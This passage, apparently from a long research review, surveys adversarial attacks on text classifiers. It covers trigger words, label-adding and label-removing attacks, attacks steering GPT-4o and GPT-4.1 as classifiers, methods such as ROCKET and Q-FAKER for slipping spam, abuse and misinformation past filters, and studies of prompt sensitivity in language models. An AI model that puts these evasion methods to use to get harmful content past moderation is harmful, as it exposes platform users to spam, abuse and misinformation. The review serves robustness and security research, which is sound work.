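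Next, instead of searching with gradients, they took words with the strongest statistical association with "contradiction" and put them in front of the second sentences of entailment pairs. With three such words, the model's accuracy on these pairs fell to between 1.5% and 3.8%. This is better evidence than the ranking alone, because it shows that a word's statistical association is enough to make it work as a trigger. A negation might change the meaning of the sentence, but one of the three words only named a household device. The model had learned which words tend to appear in contradictions, and could use them to predict the label without comparing the two sentences.

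Wallace and colleagues suspect that "entailment" is hard to force because the models associate it with overlap in wording between the two sentences. A fixed word can't create that overlap with every possible first sentence. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results. If it is right, the failed triggers are evidence of a shortcut that this kind of attack cannot exploit.

### Adding and removing labels

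When a classifier returns several labels, an attacker can try to remove a correct label or add an incorrect one. Qaraei and Babbar (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for Extreme Multilabel Text Classification*, studied both attacks on models that choose from more than 13,000 product labels or about 31,000 Wikipedia labels. These models rank all the labels and return the top few, such as the top five. A *positive-targeted* attack succeeds when it pushes a chosen correct label out of the top few, and a *negative-targeted* attack succeeds when it brings a chosen incorrect label in.

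Both attacks mask each word in turn to see how the chosen label's score changes, then replace the important words with suggestions from BERT. The first attack looks for words that support the label, and the second for replacements that raise its score. Qaraei and Babbar tried to change one label at a time, using texts where the model was right about that label.

| Model and texts | Removing a correct label | Adding an incorrect label | Adding an incorrect but related label |
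|---|---|---|---|
| APLC-XLNet, Wikipedia | 89.9% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| APLC-XLNet, Amazon | 85.1% | 49.1% | 53.7% |
| AttentionXML, Wikipedia | 96.7% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| AttentionXML, Amazon | 84.4% | 2.0% | 12.1% |

Removing a label is easier because the words that support it are already in the text. To add a label, the attacker has to search the whole vocabulary for words that favour it and fit them in. Successful removals also needed fewer edits, changing at most 2.2% of the words on average, compared with 3.3% to 7.4% for additions.

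The last column covers texts that already had a label from the same group as the target, as when an attacker tries to add "canoeing" to a product labelled "sailing". Some of the successful attacks here may not have produced errors. Datasets with so many labels often omit some that apply, so the target label may have been correct from the start, or the new words may have made it correct.

Rare labels were especially easy to remove. With stricter limits on the edits, the success rate was more than 30 percentage points higher for the rarest labels than for the most common ones. In one example, replacing a single word in an article about Gregg shorthand moved the label "shorthand" from fifth place to seventh, and out of the top five. In all seven published examples, the label started in fourth or fifth place, so a drop of one or two places was enough to remove it. Giving rare labels more weight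 during training lowered the success rate for the rarest ones by 10 to 40 percentage points.

These success tests concern one chosen label. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* instead measures how much of the whole label set an attack removes. If Y is the set of labels before the attack and Y′ the set after it, the score for one text is

1 − |Y ∩ Y′| / |Y|,

and the overall success rate is the average over all texts. Removing one of two labels scores 0.5. But an edit that adds a wrong label and removes nothing scores 0. The measure therefore can't detect an attack whose only aim is to add a label.

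### Steering a language model without seeing its probabilities

The same 2025 work also attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as classifiers of emotions and of film reviews, the latter on a five-point scale. It is hard to target a specific label in this setting because the attacker sees only the model's answers, which may include labels not listed in the prompt.

The attack, TDOA, gets around this by training a small substitute model. It collects the victim model's outputs for 50 texts, sorts the texts and outputs into three clusters of similar meaning, and trains the substitute to predict the cluster. For each text under attack, it picks the cluster furthest away in meaning and swaps in synonyms that push the substitute's prediction towards that cluster. It stops when the substitute's prediction changes or the new text is no longer similar enough to the original, and only sends the result to the victim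 after that.

| Texts and victim | Success with one attempt | Success with up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions, GPT-4o | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| Emotions, GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 75.2% |
| Film reviews, GPT-4o | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| Film reviews, GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 80.7% |

When the attack did not aim at the furthest cluster, its average success rate with one attempt fell from 45.5% to 37.1%. Having GPT-4o paraphrase each text before classification weakened the attack but did not stop it. On emotions, the success rate with one attempt fell to 21.4% against GPT-4o and 36.0% against GPT-4.1. The single attempt does not include the 50 queries used to prepare the substitute, although an attacker can use the same substitute for many texts.

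TDOA uses a target during its search, but these success rates are untargeted because any change in the victim's answer counts. *JevAdvBench* also counts any wrong answer as a success, even when the added text supports a particular one. Neither set of figures shows how often an attacker could obtain a specific label from a language model. TDOA's test is also looser than a test for a wrong label, because it counts a change from "positive" to "very positive", or from "joy" to "happy", even though the last two are nearly the same answer.

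## What real attackers want from a text filter

A spammer wants a filter to let an advertisement through and gains nothing if it blocks someone's holiday email, although both errors count as successes in an attack that accepts any wrong label. The spammer also doesn't need to preserve the wording of a particular message or hide the edits from its reader. Research on security therefore needs different rules from research on average robustness.

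### Matching the rules to a real situation

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) is mostly about image classifiers, but spam is one of its main cases. It describes an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender, and sorts these games by what the attacker has to achieve besides getting a wrong label.

| What the attacker has to do | Real situation |
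|---|---|
| Change a given input so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| Keep the content of a given input | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Submit something that looks like a real input | Getting a banned person past face recognition while guards watch |
| Deliver some content, in any form | Email spam, malware |
| Nothing else | Unlocking a stolen phone |

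"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" argues that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers for the sake of security should name at least one convincing situation where an attacker would face those rules. It found no such situation for the rules that well over fifty papers on defences had assumed, in which the attacker starts from a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. An attacker may prefer a subtle change, because it could work for longer or be easier to deny, but will make an obvious one if the subtle one fails.

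Neither assumption fits spam. The recipient never sees an earlier version to compare the message with, and there may not be one, because the spammer can write a new message from scratch. A low attack success rate therefore does not make a filter safe, since the rate is an average over texts that a researcher picked, and a spammer can try many drafts. If an attack works on only 6.5% of messages, a spammer who tries it on 50 different drafts has about a 97% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the outcomes are independent. Real drafts resemble each other, so the true chance is probably lower.

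An attacker may not need to edit anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits ordinary examples and waits for the model to make a mistake. A filter that catches 99% of spam lets through 10,000 of every million unedited spam messages. If a defence against small edits lowers the catch rate to 98%, that number doubles. Many of the published defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed increased the error rate on unedited inputs.

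They point to work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley as a better model. Spammers were already misspelling words that filters associate with spam, so the three researchers built a filter that resisted this trick. The filter could still fail in the worst case, but it was useful because the trick was common.

### Four roles for adversarial texts

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, made a similar argument about text. Their first premise is that adversarial texts have four roles:

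- **Security:** revealing practical problems in models that guard against misuse.
- **Evaluation:** measuring how a model copes with unusual input.
- **Explainability:** showing what a model's decisions depend on.
- **Augmentation:** providing extra training data.

Security roughly corresponds to forcing an output, and evaluation to measuring robustness. Explainability covers part of the search for over-sensitivity and over-stability.

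The second premise is that these roles need different rules. A developer who wants training data needs clean, lightly edited examples, whereas someone posting abuse only needs it to get past the filter and be understood. The third is that most papers mix the roles, claiming to reveal security problems while testing something else. Of the 11 attack papers surveyed, only three used a task such as detecting fake news or hate speech, while the others used only tasks such as classifying sentiment, news topics or sentence pairs.

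Chen and colleagues conclude that security research should use security tasks and adopt the aims of real attackers. They assume an attacker who sees only the filter's decision, can make few queries but can make visible edits, and may know nothing about machine learning.

They also question attacks that use a model's probabilities but not its gradients, which include TextFooler and most other common attacks. Outsiders usually can't see the probabilities, and developers testing their own model can see the gradients too, so these attacks suit neither group. The claim about outsiders was fair for platform filters in 2022, but it is too broad now that typed decision models return probabilities to any customer. A platform that builds its filter on such a model can still hide the probabilities from its users.

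Other researchers have insisted on invisible edits. Zhang and colleagues thought that misspellings and grammatical errors made poor practical attacks, because people notice them and grammar checkers can detect them. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still calls imperceptibility necessary. Detection by software is the stronger objection, since readers' tolerance for typos doesn't help the attacker if a spelling checker removes them first. Detection by people is a problem for fake news, which has to convince its readers, but not for insults, which only have to be understood. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent, so they treat fluency as a secondary goal.

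### The security definition of success

These arguments lead to a different test of success. Let m(x) be the message that the attacker wants text x to deliver, and let b be the number of queries the attacker can afford. An altered text x′ succeeds if

f(x′) = "allow", m(x′) = m(x), and the search used at most b queries.

Keeping the true label, as a robustness measurement requires, is not enough for a real attacker. An advertisement that loses its phone number is still spam, but it is useless to the spammer. If the attacker has no fixed text to start from, x′ meets the second condition by delivering any message worth sending. The number of changed words does not matter for this test, and grammar matters only if poor grammar would stop the message from working.

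The budget b is small because every failed query is an attempted violation that the platform can see. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, a social media site might ban an account the first time it tries to post prohibited material. Security therefore depends on the whole service, including account limits and user reports, and a weak classifier may be good enough if the rest works well.

### Simple edits against academic attacks

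To test attacks under these rules, Chen and colleagues assembled Advbench, ten datasets covering misinformation, disinformation, abusive language, spam and sensitive information. It is unrelated to the later AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether chatbots can be made to comply. Some of the labels only approximate the real problem. One dataset uses satire as its examples of misinformation, and another treats unverified product reviews as disinformation.

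The team trained a BERT classifier on each dataset, with accuracies between 92.1% and 99.7%. They then compared five published attacks with their own, ROCKET, which makes simple changes to characters and adds unrelated text without using a dictionary or language model. All the attacks had access only to the classifier's decisions. The table shows success rates for three of the attacks and the average number of queries for two.

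| Texts | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET | Queries, BERT-Attack | Queries, ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 0.4% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 3,967 | 300 |
| Satirical news (SATNews) | 2.9% | 30.6% | 4.4% | 5,102 | 324 |
| Unverified reviews (Amazon-LB) | 9.0% | 43.0% | 38.7% | 1,625 | 219 |
| Computer-generated reviews (CGFake) | 18.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 401 | 37 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets (HSOL) | 10.4% | 56.8% | 72.4% | 139 | 19 |
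| Toxic comments (Jigsaw2018) | 12.5% | 40.4% | 64.2% | 451 | 79 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 4,336 | 60 |
| Spam (Enron) | 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.5% | 2,955 | 57 |
| Sensitive emails (EDENCE) | 23.9% | 90.3% | 84.5% | 141 | 21 |
| Sensitive emails (FAS) | 17.4% | 92.4% | 82.0% | 306 | 53 |

BERT-Attack and ROCKET each have the higher success rate on five datasets, but ROCKET needs far fewer queries and its texts are much more likely to keep their harmful meaning. Human annotators rated how well 100 altered texts per attack kept that meaning, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). On abusive language, ROCKET averaged 1.98 and BERT-Attack 0.35, so at most 17.5% of BERT-Attack's texts can have received the top score. If each attack's share of top scores is the same for the hateful tweets, counting only texts that fully keep their meaning lowers BERT-Attack's success rate there from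 56.8% to about 10%, but ROCKET's only from 72.4% to about 71%.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the academic attacks, because most of them cannot search properly without probabilities, and the researchers did not include one designed for labels only, such as that version of HydraText. They also tuned ROCKET's settings for each task based on how well it worked, and the query counts leave out this tuning.

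ROCKET is not entirely realistic either. Its altered tweets differ from the originals by an average of more than 1,000 characters, but an ordinary tweet is limited to 280. The results support the claim that crude edits can work, but the exact success rate on tweets is weak evidence of what an attacker could post.

The crude edits also got past a defence designed for a different kind of attack. This defence looks for words that seem to have replaced more common ones and swaps them back. It recovered the correct label for 85% of the hateful tweets disguised by TextFooler, but only 13% of those disguised by ROCKET. A platform that tested the defence only against TextFooler would have greatly overestimated its protection against crude edits.

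### Getting misinformation past a detector

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that covers hyperpartisan news, propaganda, fact checking and rumours. It has about 400 texts to attack for each task. Each altered text receives a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

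Confusion is 1 if the detector's decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, the automatic similarity measure that the BeamAttack study also used. The character score is 1 minus the ratio of the Levenshtein distance to the length of the longer text. The attack's overall score is the average over all texts, including those where the attack failed.

In one example, an attack replaced "Despite" with "Given" at the start of a 131-character sentence, and the detector stopped classifying the sentence as propaganda. The swap takes six character edits, so the character score is 1 − 6/131, or about 0.95. If the semantic score were 0.80, the BODEGA score would be 0.76.

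This scoring gives subtlety much more weight than Chen and colleagues do. If an attacker adds 1,000 characters to an 80-character insult, the character score is about 0.07, even if every reader still understands the insult. The penalty makes more sense for a fake news story that has to look genuine, so a single formula can't represent every attacker.

Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks in two ways. In the first, an attack succeeded if it changed the detector's decision at all. The second used only misinformation that the detector had caught, and an attack succeeded if the detector labelled the altered text credible. The table gives the best attack's score in each case, for BERT and for Gemma-7B, a larger language model that Google released in 2024.

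| Task | BERT, any change | BERT, misinformation passes | Gemma-7B, any change | Gemma-7B, misinformation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Attack scores for rumour detection roughly double when the attacker only has to get rumours through, compared with when any change in the classifier's decision counts. The average over all texts, which makes rumour detection look like the hardest task to attack, therefore understates the security risk. For fact checking, the average makes the detector look weaker than it is against an attacker trying to get false claims through.

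Gemma-7B, the larger model, was not consistently safer than BERT. When the goal was to get misinformation past the classifier, the best attack scored lower on BERT than on Gemma-7B in three of the four tasks, although Gemma-7B classified unaltered texts more accurately in two of those three.

The researchers also read 80 altered texts from a test of BERT-Attack on a small neural network, the 20 highest-scoring from each task. They judged that 66 of the 80 had kept their meaning, but only 12 of the 20 rumours had. In one fact-checking text, the attack changed a film's year from 1986 to 1987, which made a true claim false. Because the researchers read only the highest-scoring texts, the share for all successful attacks may well be lower.

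Unlike a real platform, BODEGA lets the attacker see the detector's confidence and send unlimited queries. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that platforms currently reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation. On hyperpartisan news, BERT-Attack changed 90% of decisions but needed an average of 910 queries per article. This is evidence that the detectors have a weakness, but not that someone could exploit it through an ordinary account.

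### When the attacker cannot query the filter

At the other extreme, the attacker gets no feedback. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) studied an attacker who knows what the filter is for but can't see its decisions, parameters or training data. The attacker trains a substitute classifier on a different dataset for the same task, then keeps the first half of the original text and has a language model write a new second half that the substitute is likely to misclassify. The attacker submits only this version, hoping that the real filter makes the same mistake.

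Q-FAKER was tested on 1,000 texts from each of eight Advbench datasets. It got 54.6% and 43.3% of the texts past the two detectors of sensitive information, but only 5.1% and 0.7% past the two spam filters. The strongest competing attack, CT-GAT, had up to ten queries per text and reached 4.1% and 10.0% on sensitive information. TextFooler scored 0% on all four of these datasets, which was almost inevitable because it uses one query per word just to rank the words, and even the shorter texts average over 20 words. Its scores show that TextFooler is unsuitable when few queries are allowed, but not that the detectors can resist synonyms.

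Feedback still helps the attacker. On one of the sensitive-information datasets, ROCKET reached 84.5% with about 21 queries per text, while Q-FAKER reached 54.6% with no queries. Each study trained its own BERT classifier, so this comparison is approximate.

Replacing half a text could easily remove the message that the attacker wanted to send. Na and colleagues asked four people to check samples from two datasets. These reviewers correctly labelled 82% of the altered sensitive emails, compared with 84% of the originals, and 94% of the altered spam, compared with 97%. They rated how well the meaning was preserved at about 3.8 out of 5 for both datasets. The altered texts therefore usually keep their label but may lose some content. An email meant to leak a particular secret is useless to the attacker if the secret was in the half that was replaced.

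### Whether unrealistic attacks still help

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper with Gilmer, objected in a footnote that research on small changes can reveal how neural networks work and where they fail, and that this basic research may later matter for security. Finding a weakness early also gives defenders time. *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that some researchers may see their work this way but present it as a response to real threats because they think publication requires it.

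ROCKET itself gives the objection some support, because Chen and colleagues took its edits partly from real users and partly from academic papers, including the HotFlip paper. Earlier research on artificial attacks had therefore described some of the weaknesses that the more realistic attack exploited.

Gilmer and colleagues see such research as a contribution to machine learning, but reply that claims about security need evidence from realistic attacks. Defences against small changes often fail against such attacks. The researchers tested the best available defence for a handwritten-digit classifier, which nobody had broken within the limits it was designed for, by letting the attacker change the picture's background freely. The digits remained easy to read, but the classifier's accuracy under attack was 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a random line across the picture, needed a median of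 six queries to find an error.

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training models on unrealistic attacks, which take little compute to generate, helps them resist realistic ones. The training worked well for detecting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. It gave limited help for text and little or none for malware, and generating more unrealistic examples did not close the gap for either.

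For text, however, Dyrmishi and colleagues counted TextFooler's synonym swaps as realistic and DeepWordBug's character edits as unrealistic. Chen and colleagues would reverse these labels for someone trying to get abuse past a filter. The experiment therefore suggests that training a filter on misspellings gives it only limited protection against synonyms. A platform worried about abusive posts needs to know instead whether a filter trained on synonym swaps can withstand misspellings.

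## Finding harmless edits that change the prediction

To repair a classifier, a developer needs to know which harmless edits make it fail, and why. Robust accuracy shows neither, because it doesn't record which edit caused the error. Like a robustness test, a probe for over-sensitivity uses edits that keep the true label, but it applies the same kind of edit to many texts and counts how often the prediction changes.

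In the restaurant example, an attack on "The meal was dreadful" might replace "dreadful" with "dire" or "lousy" and then continue to the next comment. A probe would replace "dreadful" with "dire" in every comment that contains it. If most of the predictions change, the developer has good reason to check how the model scores "dire". An edit that flips the prediction for 5% of all comments is more useful here than a bizarre one that works only once. The probe measures how often one defined kind of edit changes the prediction, so the result doesn't depend on how well an attack searches, but it also doesn't show the worst case.

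### Rules that work on many texts

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, automated the search for such edits. Their program starts with single texts. It translates a sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English, which produces many possible paraphrases with a probability for each. It scores how well a paraphrase x′ preserves the meaning of the original x by

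S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)),

where P(x′ | x) is the probability that the round trip turns x into x′, and P(x | x) is the probability that it returns x unchanged. The division is there because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability thinly over them. Ribeiro and colleagues used human judgements to set the minimum score at 0.0008, so a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less likely than the original sentence and still count as equivalent. The program submits the paraphrases to the model until one changes the prediction.

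It then turns each successful paraphrase into find-and-replace rules. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the simplest rule is "What" → "Which". The program also proposes narrower rules that include the next word or its part of speech, such as "What" → "Which" before any noun. It discards rules that it estimates will change the meaning more than 10% of the time. The simple rule fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". The program then repeatedly picks the remaining rule that changes the prediction for the most texts not already covered, giving more weight to close paraphrases. Finally, people read the chosen rules and reject any that change the meaning.

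The table shows some of the rules for a sentiment classifier that the researchers trained on film reviews.

| Rule | Correct predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| "is" → "was" | 4% |
| "movie" → "film" | 2% |
| "film" → "movie" | 1% |
| "this" → "that" | 1% |
| "The movie is", "The dialog is" and so on → "It is" | 1% |

These percentages are out of all the sentences the classifier labelled correctly, including those a rule leaves unchanged, so the rate among sentences that contain "movie" is higher than 2%. In the published examples, replacing "movie" with "film" turned negative predictions positive and the opposite swap turned positive ones negative, so the classifier apparently associated "film" with more positive sentiment.

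The method also worked on a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. Changing "What" to "Which" before a noun flipped 3.9% of its correct answers, and changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2%. The researchers could attribute the first effect to the training data, where no question began with "Which", and the second to the question writers, who probably used American spelling.

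Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules of their own. Their rules flipped 3.3% of the correct sentiment predictions, while the automatic rules that the same people accepted flipped 10.9%. The automatic rules still needed vetting, since the experts accepted an average of 17.3 out of 20 for sentiment but only 8.7 out of 20 for pictures. The program also misses some paraphrases that people find, because translation tends to keep a sentence's structure.

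To repair the sentiment classifier, the researchers applied 16 widely accepted rules to its training data and retrained it. Its error rate on test sentences edited with those rules fell from 12.6% to 3.4%, with no significant change in accuracy on ordinary sentences. Because the same rules produced the training and test edits, the result shows that the classifier learned to handle these 16 patterns, but doesn't show that it became less over-sensitive in general.

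### Invariance tests on commercial classifiers

With CheckList, the tester chooses the kind of edit in advance. *Beyond Accuracy* reports CheckList invariance tests run in late 2019 on the sentiment classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold as online services. The tests used unlabelled tweets to airlines. A prediction failed only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, so a borderline tweet whose label changed after a smaller shift did not count. The paper also reports results for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews.

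| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace neutral words with other neutral words | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% |
| Add a random web address or username | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 7.4% |
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 2.4% |

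These are failure rates for arbitrary edits of each kind, because nobody searched for the most damaging username or typo. The rates also differ by service in ways that a single robustness score would not show. Google's classifier was most sensitive to place names, and Amazon's to web addresses and usernames. The services have changed since then, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Microsoft's own team used the method to find many previously unknown bugs in a five-hour session, although their classifier had already been tested extensively.

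A classifier can have a low failure rate on invariance tests and still classify poorly. One that returned "positive" for every text would pass them all. RoBERTa matched or beat all three services on four of the five tests, but it mislabelled 81.8% of simple neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", because its training data had only positive and negative labels.

### Testing for both errors

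Niu and Bansal therefore also tested for over-stability, using dialogue models, which write replies instead of choosing labels. One of them, VHRED, answers technical-support questions about the Ubuntu operating system. The researchers compared its replies with those a person had written. Their main score, activity F1, measures the overlap in technical verbs such as "install" on a scale from 0 to 100. VHRED scored only 5.94 on unedited messages, partly because many different replies can suit the same message.

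| Edit | Reply should | F1 on edited messages | The same, after training on the edit | F1 on unedited messages after that training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring words | stay | 6.10 | 6.47 | 6.42 |
| Drop common words | stay | 5.49 | 6.23 | 6.29 |
| Substitute listed paraphrases | stay | 5.38 | 6.39 | 6.32 |
| Paraphrase with a neural network | stay | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 |
| Add grammar errors | stay | 5.60 | 5.93 | 6.05 |
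| Negate a verb | change | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 |
| Substitute an antonym | change | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 |

The first five edits test for over-sensitivity. Generated paraphrases lowered F1 the most, by more than a quarter. Some of that drop may be due to changes in meaning, since human raters gave the paraphrases only 3.26 out of 5 for preserving it. Niu and Bansal found that grammar errors probably affected VHRED because it treated words like "cake" and "cakes" as unrelated. When they rebuilt it to use word fragments, so that "cakes" became "cake" plus "s", grammar errors lowered its score only from 5.99 to 5.86, which was not a significant drop.

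The last two edits test for over-stability, so a lower score is better. Suppose an edit changes "I want some coffee" to "I don't want some coffee". The score still compares the model's reply with a person's reply to the *original* message, perhaps a promise to bring coffee. That reply no longer fits, so a model that handles the negation correctly should reply differently and score lower. VHRED scored 6.06, not significantly different from 5.94.

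Ordinary training on the negated messages would have made this worse, because it would have paired them with the old replies. Niu and Bansal instead added a *max-margin* penalty,

max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s)),

where s is the original message, a the altered one, t the person's reply to s, and M is 0.1. The penalty disappears only when the model considers the reply at least 10.5% more likely after the original message than after the altered one. With this training, F1 on negated messages fell to 5.01 but stayed at 6.07 on unedited ones, so the model had not simply become worse at everything.

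A lower F1 shows only that the model moved away from the old reply, since an irrelevant reply would lower it too. The 6.06 also doesn't mean that VHRED repeated itself. Its replies to the negated messages had an embedding-based similarity of 0.69 to its earlier ones, close to the 0.71 measured when neighbouring words were swapped. People comparing replies to unedited messages preferred the original model 41% of the time and the model trained on negation 34% of the time, with the rest tied.

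The evidence of over-stability is clearer in the second task, where two programs exchange messages to find the one entry that their private lists have in common. They normally succeed 94% of the time. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word except the names of items in the lists with a random word, the success rate was 95%. The programs relied on the names and ignored the rest of the conversation.

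### Wording, format and option order in language models

When a large language model is the classifier, a researcher can edit the instructions in the prompt instead of the text being classified. As long as the task stays the same, this removes much of the doubt about the true label, because the sentiment of a review, for example, does not depend on how the instructions are worded.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews the earlier work. PromptBench, a benchmark whose paper was later renamed PromptRobust, measured how much accuracy drops when prompts contain misspellings, changed words or altered sentences. FormatSpread varied only spacing, capitals and separators, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. A third project, with 20 models and 39 tasks, found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model ranked first.

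Newer models are still sensitive to such changes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, 2026) asked ten models to rate 200 film-review sentences from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), then reversed the scale so that 1 meant very positive. When the models always chose their most likely answer, the reversal changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of the ratings, even after the reversed ratings were converted back to the original scale. Models in ordinary use often choose their words partly at random, so the researchers also ran the test with some randomness and measured how often the same prompt gave two different ratings.

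| Model | Numbering reversed, most likely answer | Numbering reversed, with randomness | Same prompt twice, with randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 13.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5% | 18.5% | 6.0% |

The last column serves the same purpose as the noise floor in *JevAdvBench*. Without it, DeepSeek V4 Pro would look like the model most affected by the numbering, but most of its changes may be noise. The numbering's effect was significantly larger than the noise for six of the ten models. Other changes to the prompt could have a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave at least two different ratings to 61.5% of the sentences when the researchers moved the labelled examples in the prompt from before the sentence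 to after it, or split them around it.

Rewording the instructions has a similar effect. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 models on tasks with a fixed set of answers. In a typical pair of instructions, one asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". They compared how often a model gave the same answer to both wordings with how often it did so when they repeated one wording. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points for judging factual accuracy and 18.1 points for rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, repeated its coherence rating 91.6% of the time with identical instructions and 73.6% with reworded ones.

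The subtraction can mislead when a model is very noisy. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating only 67.0% of the time with identical instructions and 61.6% with different ones. The difference is small, but the model isn't stable. Its ratings already varied so much with identical instructions that changing the instructions could reduce agreement only a little further. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave such cases out of their averages. They did not independently check that the instructions in each pair call for the same judgement, so some of the measured effect may be a reasonable response to a different question.

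The effect of option order on typed decision models depends heavily on their design. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) swapped two answer options in questions about social groups. The swap never changed Von's answers, because that model's design makes the order irrelevant. It changed between 0.1% and 2.1% of Jev's answers and between 22% and 33% of Laya's, depending on the category of question. In *Maya a1* (2026), rotating the five answer options changed Laya's answer on 31.7% of 82 hardware descriptions, but changed no answers from a related model that processes the options in parallel.

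*Maya a1* also has results for an ordinary language model, Gemma 4 31B, which changed only one of 106 sentiment labels. This is far below the rates that Wang, Zhou and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. Gemma had three labels to choose from and was right 99.4% of the time, so few of the texts can have been borderline. On a five-point scale, many texts fall between two neighbouring ratings, and a small edit can change the answer. The results on coherence fit this explanation, as does Wang, Zhou and colleagues' finding that using fewer labels was the only change they tested that consistently improved both accuracy and stability.

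### Whether the model is at fault

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested multiple-choice science questions with 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma 2 by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. When a second language model checked the full answers instead, the standard deviation of that accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

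But accuracy can stay stable even when individual answers change. In the same work, people graded answers to 300 questions from six datasets under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions had answers that were consistently right or consistently wrong. As with the word swaps in *perturber*, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so a probe has to count changes in both directions.

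Vague prompts are another cause. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared minimal prompts, which contain no instructions, with prompts that describe the task and list the labels. With ten prompts of each kind, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69.2% on film-review sentiment with minimal prompts and 85.4% with instructions, and the standard deviation fell from 7.3 to 4.3 points. But instructions made the base models less accurate on news topics, so vagueness is only part of the explanation. Adding two labelled examples per label to the minimal prompts also helped, raising the average of Llama's instruction-tuned version from 84.8% to 95.1% and cutting the standard deviation from 4.0 to 0.4 points.

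Sadrieh found that, across four models, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular example. A wording that causes an error on one text may prevent one on another, so there may be no equivalent of the "movie" and "film" rules for a developer to find and fix. The developer can instead ask in several wordings and combine the answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that this made language models' judgements substantially more stable.

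### When the true label should change

An edit can keep a text's meaning and still not be harmless. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing "why" to "wherefore". A classifier that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English may well be right to change its prediction after this edit. The program that Ribeiro and colleagues built would still record a bug, because it checks only that the meaning is the same and the prediction is different. Retraining on the edited text with its old label would then teach the classifier to ignore evidence it needs.

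Whether an edit is harmless depends on the task. Changing "color" to "colour" should not affect an answer about a picture, but it could affect whether a text is classified as American or British English. *Beyond Accuracy* includes two similar tests of a classifier that detects duplicate questions. Changing a person's name in both questions should not change the answer, but changing it in only one means the questions are about different people. BERT failed the first test on 11.8% of pairs and the second on 35.1%.

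The correct response is less clear in *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026). Across 11 language models, changing demographic details altered 2.2% of decisions on average, while changing details about authority altered 5.8%, rising to 10.9% in hiring. Some of those changed hiring decisions may be good judgement, since an applicant's credentials often should affect the decision, though their name should not.

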